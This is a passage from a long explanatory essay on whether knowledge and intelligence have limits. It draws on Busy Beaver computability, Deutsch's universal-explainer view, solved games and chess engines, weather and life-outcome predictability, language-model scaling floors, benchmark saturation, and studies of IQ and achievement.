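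Mathematicians can settle whether the 215-state machine halts by adding an axiom that ZF is consistent. But no program can supply the right new axioms for every number of states, because it could then compute the whole function, which is impossible. Aaronson writes that each further value needs "fresh insights and ultimately even fresh axioms".

Without outside help, a program that never makes a mistake can list only finitely many Busy Beaver values. If it listed infinitely many, we could find an upper limit for any value by waiting for the program to list one for a larger number of states. As explained above, no program can provide such limits for every number of states.

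A program that is allowed to make mistakes can eventually find the longest run of any halting machine with a given number of states. It runs all the machines of that size side by side and guesses that the longest run to have halted so far is the answer. Each longer run that halts refutes the current guess and replaces it. After finitely many corrections the guess is right and stays right, but no program can always tell when that has happened. This resembles Deutsch's account of knowledge as conjecture and criticism. For five states, the guess was correct in 1989 but was proved only 35 years later.

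### Fitch's unknowable truths

The logician Frederic Fitch published a different argument in 1963. He showed that if some truth is never known, then some truth cannot be known. Let p be a truth that nobody ever knows. For example, suppose a certain oak tree had an odd number of leaves at noon on a day in 1700, and nobody ever finds this out. Let q be the statement "p is true, and nobody ever knows p."

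1. By assumption, q is true.
2. Suppose somebody knows q.
3. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so this person knows p.
4. Nobody can know something false, so the other half of q must also be true: nobody ever knows p.
5. This contradicts step 3, so nobody can know q.

The argument holds if one accepts the two principles about knowledge in steps 3 and 4, and few philosophers reject either. It means that if every truth can be known, then each truth is in fact known by somebody at some time.

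This is not much of an obstacle to science, however. Somebody could have counted the leaves and learned p, which would have made q false. The unknowable truth is about people's ignorance, and learning more about the tree removes that ignorance.

Knowledge could grow forever even if every truth is eventually learned. Similarly, someone who counts 1, 2, 3 and so on without stopping never finishes, but eventually reaches every whole number.

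### From endless truths to important knowledge

Explanatory knowledge could be finite even if there are infinitely many facts. For example, one can keep adding 1 to a number and write down a new fact each time, but a single rule for addition covers all of these sums, so they may need only one explanation.

Gödel's theorem partly answers this objection. No finite set of axioms covers all the truths of arithmetic, so mathematicians could keep adding axioms that tell them something new. But most of the new axioms might interest nobody.

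The Busy Beaver function suggests that at least some of them are interesting. Goldbach's conjecture, one of the oldest open problems in mathematics, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine with only 25 states tests each of these numbers in turn and halts if and only if it finds a counterexample. Anyone who knew the Busy Beaver value for 25 states could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps, though the number is far too large for this to be practical. A 744-state machine halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed, is false. Aaronson concludes that fairly early values encode much of "all interesting mathematical truth". But if the interesting questions come early, the later values may add little.

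Deutsch's best answer is that people can't tell in advance what will matter. The difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes had no practical use for centuries, but since the late 1970s it has helped keep messages secret. New activities make old facts important, and Deutsch expects people's values and aims to keep improving too.

Even so, the returns could diminish. If each discovery is worth half as much as the last, their total value has a ceiling even if the discoveries never end. Rescher thought knowledge grows with the logarithm of the amount of information, which would mean slow growth without a ceiling. No one can measure the importance of discoveries well enough to tell which of these patterns they follow.

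### The case for an end

In *The End of Science* (1996), the journalist John Horgan argued that scientists had already made the greatest discoveries about nature, such as evolution, the structure of DNA, relativity and quantum mechanics. He expected later scientists mostly to fill in details, apply what they already knew, or speculate about ideas that nobody could test. Geography offers a comparison that supports his case, because once explorers have mapped all the continents, there are no new ones to discover.

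The physicist Steven Weinberg hoped for a more limited end. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), he observed that if we keep asking why things are as they are, the explanations lead back towards a few common principles. He thought physicists might one day find the theory where these explanations end. He didn't expect this to finish science, since knowing the basic laws wouldn't explain turbulence or how the mind works.

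In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan asked Deutsch whether he believed in a final theory. "No," Deutsch replied. "I guess that deeper theories will always reveal still deeper problems." Horgan had praised *The Beginning of Infinity* in a review, even though it criticises Horgan's own book, and said he often agreed with it or at least hoped it was right.

Stephen Hawking moved from Weinberg's side towards Deutsch's. In 1980 he suggested that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century. In a 2002 lecture he said he had changed his mind and was glad the search would never end. His reason was an analogy with Gödel. Physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe, so a physical theory refers to itself, as Gödel's statement does.

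This analogy doesn't rule out a final theory of the basic laws. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares changes according to a few simple rules. We know all the rules, yet no program can predict for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Physics could be like this too, and we could know all the basic laws without ever running out of things to discover about what they produce.

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Limits of Intelligence*, thinks the consequences will run out as well. He compares reality to checkers, where "there is nowhere else to go" once a player knows the rules. He argues that intelligence must have a limit because it can't go beyond understanding everything there is. He guesses that people are about nine tenths of the way to that limit.

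McGinn's own examples weaken his argument. Knowing the rules of checkers is very different from knowing how to play it perfectly. A team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer worked for 18 years before proving in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Computers already beat every human player at chess, yet McGinn doubts that superior aliens would be much better at it than people. He also says there is only so much logic to know. Logicians have a complete set of rules for the standard system of logic, but no program can decide for every statement whether it follows from those rules.

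### A finite universe

Physics provides a stronger argument that knowledge can run out. A memory of N bits has only 2^N possible arrangements, so 3 bits have 8 and 300 bits have about 2 × 10^90. Physicists have calculated limits on how much information a region of space can hold. If people and their machines can only ever use a finite amount of memory, they can record only finitely many theories. They could erase old theories to make room for new ones, but after enough changes the whole memory would have to return to an earlier arrangement.

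The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this objection in his interview *David Deutsch*. He suggested that only a finite amount of matter will ever be within reach, which would limit computation. Deutsch replied that cosmologists change their theories about every ten years, so it makes little sense to rely on their current views of the far future. He also said that nobody knows what happens at the smallest scales. He guessed that no such limit on computation exists.

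Deutsch is right that the cosmology could change. But he also said that a limit would leave his worldview intact, because people would still decide what to fill the available memory with. This is a weaker claim than that knowledge can grow forever. If memory is finite, growth must eventually stop, even if the cause is not a flaw in the human mind. The practical difference may be small for a very long time, because 2^N grows so quickly.

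Patel also suggested that slowing research productivity might be a sign that discoveries are running out. Deutsch blamed the slowdown on mistakes in academic culture, which he thinks people can correct.

### Universal explainers

Even if knowledge is endless, some of it might be beyond the understanding of some minds. Deutsch claims that people are universal explainers, meaning they can eventually understand anything that can be understood. He expects the same of future AIs with general intelligence, and believes they would also be free to choose their own goals. In his view, such minds differ in speed and memory but not in what they can eventually understand.

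The argument starts from the computer science result that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch told Patel that the brain is such a computer. People can get more speed and memory by adding machines, including any that an AI uses. Any special hardware that an ability seems to need only processes signals, so an artificial part could do the same job. Deutsch thinks engineers could in principle give an ape a human intellect by rewiring its neurons, though he says doing so would be deeply immoral.

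The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. He thinks there may be ideas that aliens could understand but people can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. McGinn has defended a similar view, which he calls cognitive closure, since the 1980s. A type of mind is cognitively closed to something if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that thing. His main example was whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He thought this property was natural but that human minds might be unable to grasp it.

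Deutsch objects that anyone can claim something is beyond understanding, so such a claim needs an explanation of why. Gödel gave one for unprovable statements, but pointing out that people are fallible is not enough. Deutsch adds that unprovable statements wouldn't stop people from understanding physics. If a law contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write the law down and study the function's properties. The definition of the Busy Beaver function, for example, is easy to understand, although nobody can work out most of its values.

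McGinn does explain one case in *Limits of Intelligence*. He writes that people are closed to a bat's experience because someone can only know what an experience is like by having a similar one. But he grants that they could overcome this limit if somebody gave them the experience of echolocation, which Deutsch would call another addition to the brain. The two therefore agree more than they first seem to, because McGinn's claim that thinking alone can't provide this knowledge is compatible with Deutsch's claim that people who can add to their brains can acquire it.

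### Differences among people

Patel asked why, if everyone can understand anything, so many people struggle with simple tasks. He cited an American survey in which 21–24% of adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, except in people with brain damage, the cause is what they have learned and want to learn. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, although nothing in his brain prevents him.

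Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, which he said was close to the figure for one person who takes the test twice. He concluded that genes must affect intelligence. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified trait, perhaps something in the twins' appearance, might lead different parents to treat them similarly.

This reply is weak by Deutsch's own standard. An unidentified trait could explain away almost any correlation, which is his complaint about claims that something is beyond understanding. But the twin studies measure how well people do on a test under ordinary conditions, so they don't show that someone with a low score could never understand quantum computing with unlimited time, help and extra memory. Patel's evidence doesn't refute Deutsch's claim, partly because the claim is hard to test by experiment and implies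 little about what people achieve in practice.

An AI could be far more capable than people just by being faster, even if people could, in principle, understand everything it understood. A chip that carries out a billion steps a second completes as many steps in one second as a person working at one step a second does in about 32 years.

### Running a program and understanding it

Another objection is that someone can run a program without understanding what it does. In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it perfectly by following a rulebook. Similarly, someone with enough paper and time could work through an AI's program by hand and write down its new theory of physics without understanding any of it.

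One common reply to Searle is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. This doesn't help Deutsch much, because he needs the person to understand the theory, and universal computation shows only that a system containing the person could. He can answer that the extra hardware should become part of the person's own thinking. But then his claim is about what people could become, and there could still be theories that no present human could grasp.

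The proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value is an intermediate case. Nobody could check all 181 million machines by hand, but mathematicians understand the methods in the proof and trust that Coq applied them correctly. The computer has therefore added speed and memory to ideas that people already understand. Rees and McGinn would have better evidence if an AI produced a proof that Coq accepted but whose central idea no mathematician could understand, even after years of study with every available aid.

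## Tasks where better thinking stops helping

Even if knowledge can grow forever, better thinking may stop helping with a particular task. One reason is that the task may be a game that somebody already plays perfectly. Another is chance. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always betting on heads wins 60% of the bets in the long run, and no amount of thought can improve on that. The third is missing information. A doctor who needs a blood test to tell two diseases apart has to guess without it, however carefully they study the symptoms.

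Chance and missing information are often hard to separate. A coin toss is random to the person calling it, but someone who measured the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb could predict the result much better. This kind of limit on prediction depends on which facts a person has, and a more intelligent agent might be better at working out which facts to collect.

### Solved and nearly solved games

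Checkers has a limit that computers have reached. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proves that perfect play leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, far too many to examine one by one, so some programs worked backwards from the end of the game, finding the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten, 39 trillion positions in all. Other programs searched forwards from the start for lines of play that lead into those known positions.

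The forward search could skip most of the game's positions, because one good reply is enough to show that White can draw after a certain move by Black. The whole proof took roughly 10^14 positions, or about one in five million.

The resulting program can't lose, but it isn't necessarily the best at beating weaker players. The proof guarantees at least a draw, but it may not show how to win if the opponent blunders. Two players who never lose could therefore differ in how often they beat everyone else. People can also get close to the limit in checkers. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

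Nobody has solved chess, so researchers have to estimate indirectly how far programs are from perfect play. One way is to give a program more time and see how much it improves. The *time odds matches* on rebel13.nl did this with Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any human. Four doublings of its time, from one second to sixteen, added 37, 35, 15 and 27 Elo points in turn. A lead of 37 points corresponds to scoring about 55% against the copy with half the time. The eight-second and sixteen-second copies drew 89% of their games against each other.

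Earlier versions gained more from extra thinking time. In an older test in Stockfish's *Useful data*, a copy given eight times as long to think was 218 points stronger, or about 73 points per doubling. The conditions were different, so the comparison is rough. The measured gains from doubling the speed of today's best programs are small but not zero. In the forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass says these programs gain almost nothing, but he gives no data.

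Draws make these numbers hard to interpret. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* about Stockfish, top programs with plenty of time often draw nearly every game from the normal starting position, which hides differences in strength. So testers start games from positions that favour one side and have each program play both sides. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14, in Elo points, when the newer version had a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move.

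| Time for Stockfish 14 | Lead from balanced openings | Lead from unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 72 | 164 |
| 4 times as much | 19 | 88 |
| 6 times as much | 12 | 63 |
| 8 times as much | 7 | 46 |

With eight times the thinking time, the older version can almost make up for its weaker play when games start from balanced openings, but it remains clearly behind when they start from unbalanced ones. The same two programs play in both columns, so part of the apparent ceiling comes from the choice of openings.

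But returns also diminish when the openings are unbalanced. In very fast games from such openings, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth about 38 points to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15. The most likely explanation is that chess is a draw with perfect play and that the best programs now rarely make a losing mistake from the normal start, though they still make mistakes in harder positions.

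Go programs are probably further from perfection, but nobody has a reliable estimate. Before computers overtook them, professionals commonly guessed that they would need a head start of three or four stones against a perfect player. In January 2018 the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, a top professional, a head start of two stones and won. If that guess was right, programs had already closed much of the gap between professionals and perfect play. But the professionals had never seen perfect play on a full-size board, so they could easily have guessed too low. A very high rating doesn't show that a program is close to perfect either. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games.

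### Winning without a queen

A program's advantage over people can be large even when its advantage over other programs is small. Leela Chess Zero, another free chess program, plays people online without one of its starting pieces. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. They drew an even faster match in which Leela started without its queen, the most powerful piece.

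In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman reports on a survey of games from spring 2025 in which Leela played without its queen. With three minutes per player and two more seconds for each move, a person needed a rating of 2767 on the website Lichess to break even when Leela had White and so moved first, and 2607 when Leela had Black.

People do better when they have more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that when Leela starts without a rook in slower games, its strength is 2300 to 2500 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Many grandmasters have higher ratings than that. Leela itself needs little time, and averaged one to two seconds per move in a 2026 challenge in which it gave up a queen in return for a knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight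 double knight odds* (2026).

A perfect opponent would almost certainly beat any player who started without a queen, so Leela's extra skill helps only because people make mistakes. Knowing the perfect moves wouldn't be enough to exploit those mistakes, because if every move loses against perfect defence, all moves are equally bad by that measure. A strong player then has to pick the move this opponent is least likely to answer correctly. The Leela project has trained separate neural networks for most of the handicaps.

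### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, and small errors in their estimate of the starting state grow. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In the computer model Charney's group used, errors doubled every five days, suggesting that forecasts would become useless after about two weeks.

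If errors always took five days to double, there would be no limit to how far ahead forecasters could predict the weather. Each time they halved the starting error, they would gain another five days, although each halving might be harder than the last. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in the detail of measurements extends forecasts by less than the one before. If the first improvement added seven days, the next three and a half, and so on, halving each time, the total would never exceed fourteen days.

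Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times. On average, this cut the error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns kept some skill for 33 days.

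No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method needs the later weather to find the starting state. But the result suggests that a model can follow the real atmosphere for a month from some starting states. It is more impressive because, in the longest runs, the researchers adjusted only about 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match.

The changes to the starting state may, however, have made up for GraphCast's own faults rather than for errors in the measured weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the altered starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, four days into the forecast, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same point. In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts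 by about as much as changing the starting state had. When they then accepted only changes to the starting state that improved both models, the gap between the two models' gains fell from 64% to 10%.

These experiments weaken the claim that chaos makes forecasts beyond two weeks impossible, but they haven't yet improved a forecast of future weather. If Vonich and Hakim are right, the current limit comes largely from missing measurements and imperfect models. Better thinking could help with both, though some of the improvement would have to come from instruments.

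### Predicting people's lives

Social scientists have looked for similar limits in people's lives. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe. It used a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave competitors 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also supplied six outcomes from when the child was fifteen:

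- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- eviction from the family home
- the family's material hardship
- whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

The competitors had to predict these outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams sent in valid entries. The organisers scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

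A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This suggests that the data contained little else that could improve the predictions, although the teams could also have all missed the same patterns.

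Six outcomes are a small sample. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues applied up to 15,160 models to each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01. The models predicted only a few outcomes fairly well, including height and household income. The researchers have so far analysed half of the families and are keeping the rest for a final check.

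Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They divide the average squared error into irreducible error, which no method can reduce without more information, and learning error, which a better algorithm could remove. Suppose two children gave identical answers to every question but later had grades of 2 and 4. The best prediction for both is 3, which is wrong by 1 each time, so the irreducible error is 1. If an algorithm predicts 3.5 for both, its average squared error is 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

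The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Some events happened after the last survey available for the predictions. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl began to struggle at school. The best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 for one boy, but he got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. In other cases the survey had left out something important, such as the neighbour who got a girl ready for school each morning.

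More intelligence would help least with the first kind of case. Even a perfect reasoner could not have predicted from a survey at age nine that a healthy father would die. Asking another question would help in the neighbour's case, but no survey can cover everything, and learning what each extra answer means takes data from more families.

In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of the error in predicting births is due to chance. They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The best model based on survey data found 66% of the people who did, and 91% of the people it picked out had a child. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.76 out of 1. A model that used only whether and when people intended to have a child scored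 0.64.

Sivak and colleagues then simulated a population in which age, partnership, intentions and luck determined who had a child. Luck included how soon a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. In a simulation of the survey, even the right model could score only 0.86 to 0.94. The real models scored well below that, so better data or methods might still help. But government register data on about four million people didn't produce better predictions than the survey of about a thousand, largely because registers don't record what people intend.

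### The floor under language models

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and some tokens are unpredictable. After "My cousin's dog is called", even an ideal reader could only guess. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a term for this unavoidable error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Lower is better.
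- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.
- A, B, α (alpha) and β (beta) are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34, so a tenfold increase in parameters divides the second term by about 2.2. Returns diminish, and they also have a limit, because L can never fall below E, which the team estimated at 1.69. Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reanalysed the data and found that the original constants fitted it poorly. They estimated E at 1.82.

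The correction reduces the apparent room for improvement. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss was about 0.25 above the floor with the original constants, but about 0.16 above it with the corrected ones. Nobody has observed the floor, and the estimate depends on extending a curve well beyond the data.

Even an exact value of E wouldn't be a limit on intelligence. E depends on the text, and would be high for lists of lottery numbers and almost zero for multiplication tables. The loss is also an average over all tokens. In a long mathematical proof, most words are easy to predict, and only a few depend on finding the right idea. A model that learned to get those few right could prove the theorem, but its average loss would barely change.

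Later work has made the formula less central. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as using new text, so running short of text need not stop progress immediately. Since 2024, developers have also rewarded models for correct answers in mathematics and programming and let them reason at length before they answer. These methods aim at solving problems, so we can't judge how well they can work from the limit on how accurately a model can predict human text.

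### Small gains and long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, calculates how small differences in error rates add up over long tasks. If a model has probability p of getting each step right, its errors are independent, and it never fixes them, then its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. It therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm.

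| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 |

A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps gains less than one percentage point on a test of those steps, but it can finish tasks ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more rounds, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single round. Models also made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were part of the conversation. Letting the models reason before each answer fixed this, but making them larger didn't.

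So p isn't constant in practice, and a model whose errors lead to more errors will complete fewer steps than the table shows. Checking lets a model complete more steps. If it corrects nine out of ten of its errors, an accuracy of 99% effectively becomes 99.9%.

The argument applies only to errors that a better model could avoid. If one step of a thousand-step task is to guess a fair coin toss, the chance of completing the task can't exceed one half, no matter how reliable the other 999 steps are.

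### Tests that run out of questions

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. This can now happen within months. Students first took the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, that February. In April, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model scored 99.5% on the contest when allowed to run code.

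ARC-AGI-2 stayed hard for AI systems only somewhat longer. Chollet's organisation released this harder successor to his ARC puzzles in March 2025, when the best AI systems scored a few per cent and people averaged about 60%. In February 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 3 Deep Think model scored 84.6%.

The top score on a test reflects which questions its designers chose. AIME has fifteen questions, written for talented teenagers to answer in three hours. Many professional mathematicians could answer nearly all of them, but they wouldn't all be equally good at research. If the answer key contains mistakes, a model that answers every question correctly will score below 100%. A high score can also overstate what a model can do, for instance if the questions and answers were in its training data.

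As scores on a benchmark approach 100%, they must rise more slowly, even if the models keep improving at the same rate. A model that goes from 50% to 90% can't gain another 40 points. Chess testers had the same problem with draws, and Stockfish's *FAQ* describes their solution, which is to start games from positions where one side has a clear advantage. Similarly, AI researchers can write harder questions, set longer tasks or use problems that nobody has solved yet. The difficulty of unsolved problems isn't limited by what the test's author already knows.

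## What extra intelligence yields in careers, science and business

A career or a company combines thousands of tasks, so a limit on one of them doesn't necessarily limit the whole. Psychologists have followed people with different test scores for decades to see how much ability helps, and economists have measured how much research it takes to keep technology improving. People often cite both kinds of research in arguments about AI, but neither group has tested a mind far more intelligent than any person.

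### Whether ability stops helping

Many people believe that extra intelligence stops helping above some level, often put at an IQ of about 120. IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 15. About one person in six scores above 115, and about one in eleven above 120.

The belief comes partly from a study by the psychologist Lewis Terman, who in the 1920s began following about 1,500 children with very high intelligence test scores. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whose scores were too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did. This is weak evidence because Nobel Prizes are so rare that a group of 1,500 would probably win none even if its members were a hundred times as likely as other people to win one.

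In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked for a score above which more ability stops helping. They used data going back to 1957 from four studies that had each followed a representative group of people in the United States or Britain, 48,558 people in all. The studies had tested the participants when they were young and later recorded how they did in education, work, health and social life. If there were such a score, success would level off above it, and a curve would fit the data better than a straight line.

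The average R² of the straight lines ranged from 0.002 to 0.256, so ability accounted for almost none of the variation in some outcomes and about a quarter of it in others. Allowing the line to bend raised R² by only 0.001 on average. Brown and colleagues found no threshold above which more ability stopped helping, and no sign that high ability does harm.

This is good evidence against a threshold at 100 or 120, but weaker evidence about higher scores. If IQ follows the usual bell curve, a sample of that size contains about 4,400 people above 120 but only about 65 above 145.

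Some psychologists have proposed a narrower threshold, above which ability no longer makes people more creative. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviews the research and finds little support for it. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and they didn't agree on where it was. J. P. Guilford, who popularized the idea, couldn't confirm it either.

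However, the link between ability and creative achievement is modest at every level. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) that found a correlation of 0.16, or 0.21 after correcting for unreliable measurements. At the higher figure, ability statistically accounts for about 4% of the variation in creative achievement (an R² of about 0.04). Most of this research used a questionnaire in which people report their own achievements, and the meta-analysis left out studies of gifted students.

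### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, includes the very high scorers that representative samples lack. Ordinary school tests are too easy to distinguish between the best pupils, so Stanley gave children aged about twelve or thirteen the SAT, a test for university applicants. Their scores varied widely, even among children in the top 1% for their age.

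About four decades later, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* reported on 1,037 men and 613 women who had been in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning. Of these, 4.1% had tenure, a permanent post, at a major research university, and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or very large companies. Together, the group had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles. These rates are far above those of the general population, but most of the group had none of these distinctions.

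Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) report in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* that, even within the top 1% of ability, differences at age thirteen correlate with differences in educational, occupational and creative outcomes decades later. Gregory Park and colleagues (2007) had found the same pattern among 2,409 people from the top 1%, who were followed for more than 25 years. Those with higher total scores achieved more, and the balance between their mathematical and verbal scores helped predict whether they would patent an invention or publish a novel. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who direct the study, say there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering.

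The study has also followed people in the top 0.01%. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 of them with 586 graduate students. *Composing Meaningful Lives* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups at age 50: 334 people in the top 0.01% and 525 people who had been doctoral students at leading science and engineering departments. The two groups had similarly extraordinary careers.

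This shows how much a test at age twelve can reveal, but it doesn't show that each further point of ability brings more success. Universities chose the doctoral students when they were in their twenties, partly for their interest in science and the work they had already done. Their test scores were probably lower on average, and if so, those other qualities made up the difference.

The gains at the very top are uncertain. In 2016, Matthew Makel and colleagues reported on another group, 259 people whom Duke University had identified in childhood as being in the top 0.01%. By the age of 40, 37% of them had doctorates, compared with about 1% of Americans. But only 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university, hardly more than the 4.1% for the top 1% as a whole. The comparison is rough, partly because the Duke group was about ten years younger and had had less time to get tenure.

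### The plateau among Swedish top earners

The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take an ability test for military service. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched about 59,000 of these men to their later wages. The men took the test at 18 or 19, and the wage records cover eleven years around the age of 40, according to a passage from the study quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023).

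Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Keuschnigg and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern for occupational prestige. Luck and social background are likely reasons why some men earn so much more than others of similar ability, according to a statement from the University of Amsterdam (2023).

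This can be consistent with the finding that more ability always helps, because the studies measured different things. Brown and colleagues measured how people's lives turn out at each level of ability, while the Swedish study measured how able people are at each wage level. An invented town of 1,000 people shows why the results can differ.

| | High scorers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100 | 900 |
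| Earn a good salary | 30 | 90 |
| Earn a fortune | 3 | 9 |

In this town, high scorers are three times as likely as other people to earn a good salary, and three times as likely to earn a fortune. They make up a quarter of each group, so average ability is the same in both, even though high ability triples a person's chance of getting into either.

The plateau may also be specific to the Swedish data. Marko Terviö's preliminary note *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish records, which also come from military tests and cover earnings at the same ages. The two countries looked very similar for the lower 90% of earners, but in Finland average ability rose even faster near the top. Of Finland's top 1% of earners, 29% were in the highest of the test's nine bands, while in Sweden that share fell steeply among the very highest earners.

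Terviö later worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg on records of more than 350,000 men in each of two countries, Finland and Norway. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports the same steep rise in both.

Nobody has explained the difference. Terviö suggests that rich Swedes may take more of their income as capital gains, which don't count as wages. He also suggests that more of the Swedes who later became rich may have made little effort on the test. Swedes took it before their service began, whereas Finns took it in the first weeks of service. He doesn't find either explanation fully convincing.

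The top 1% of earners in Finland and Norway still had an average score close to the Swedish plateau, about one standard deviation above the average for men with median earnings. Marginal Revolution takes the Finnish and Norwegian results as evidence that the very top performers in almost any field are extremely intelligent. But about one man in six scores at least as high as that top 1% average, so it is weak support for the claim, though the few hundred richest men could differ from the rest of the top 1%.

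Terviö also cites Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual patterns had filed patents, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median. Patents may be a better guide than pay to what ability adds, because an invention can benefit people other than the inventor.

### Why these studies don't extend beyond people

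An IQ score shows how someone ranks among people of the same age. A score of 145 means that they did better than about 99.9% of that group, not that they have 45% more of any ability than the average person. No score represents a mind more capable than every human, so researchers can't extrapolate from IQ scores to predict what such a mind would achieve.

Many of the outcomes are also competitive, so one person's success often prevents another's. Universities offer a limited number of permanent posts. If everyone became more intelligent, they might cure more diseases, but the top 1% of earners would still be only 1% of earners. These studies could therefore overstate what ability adds to the world as a whole. They could also understate it, since they measure a scientist's salary but not the lives that a discovery saves.

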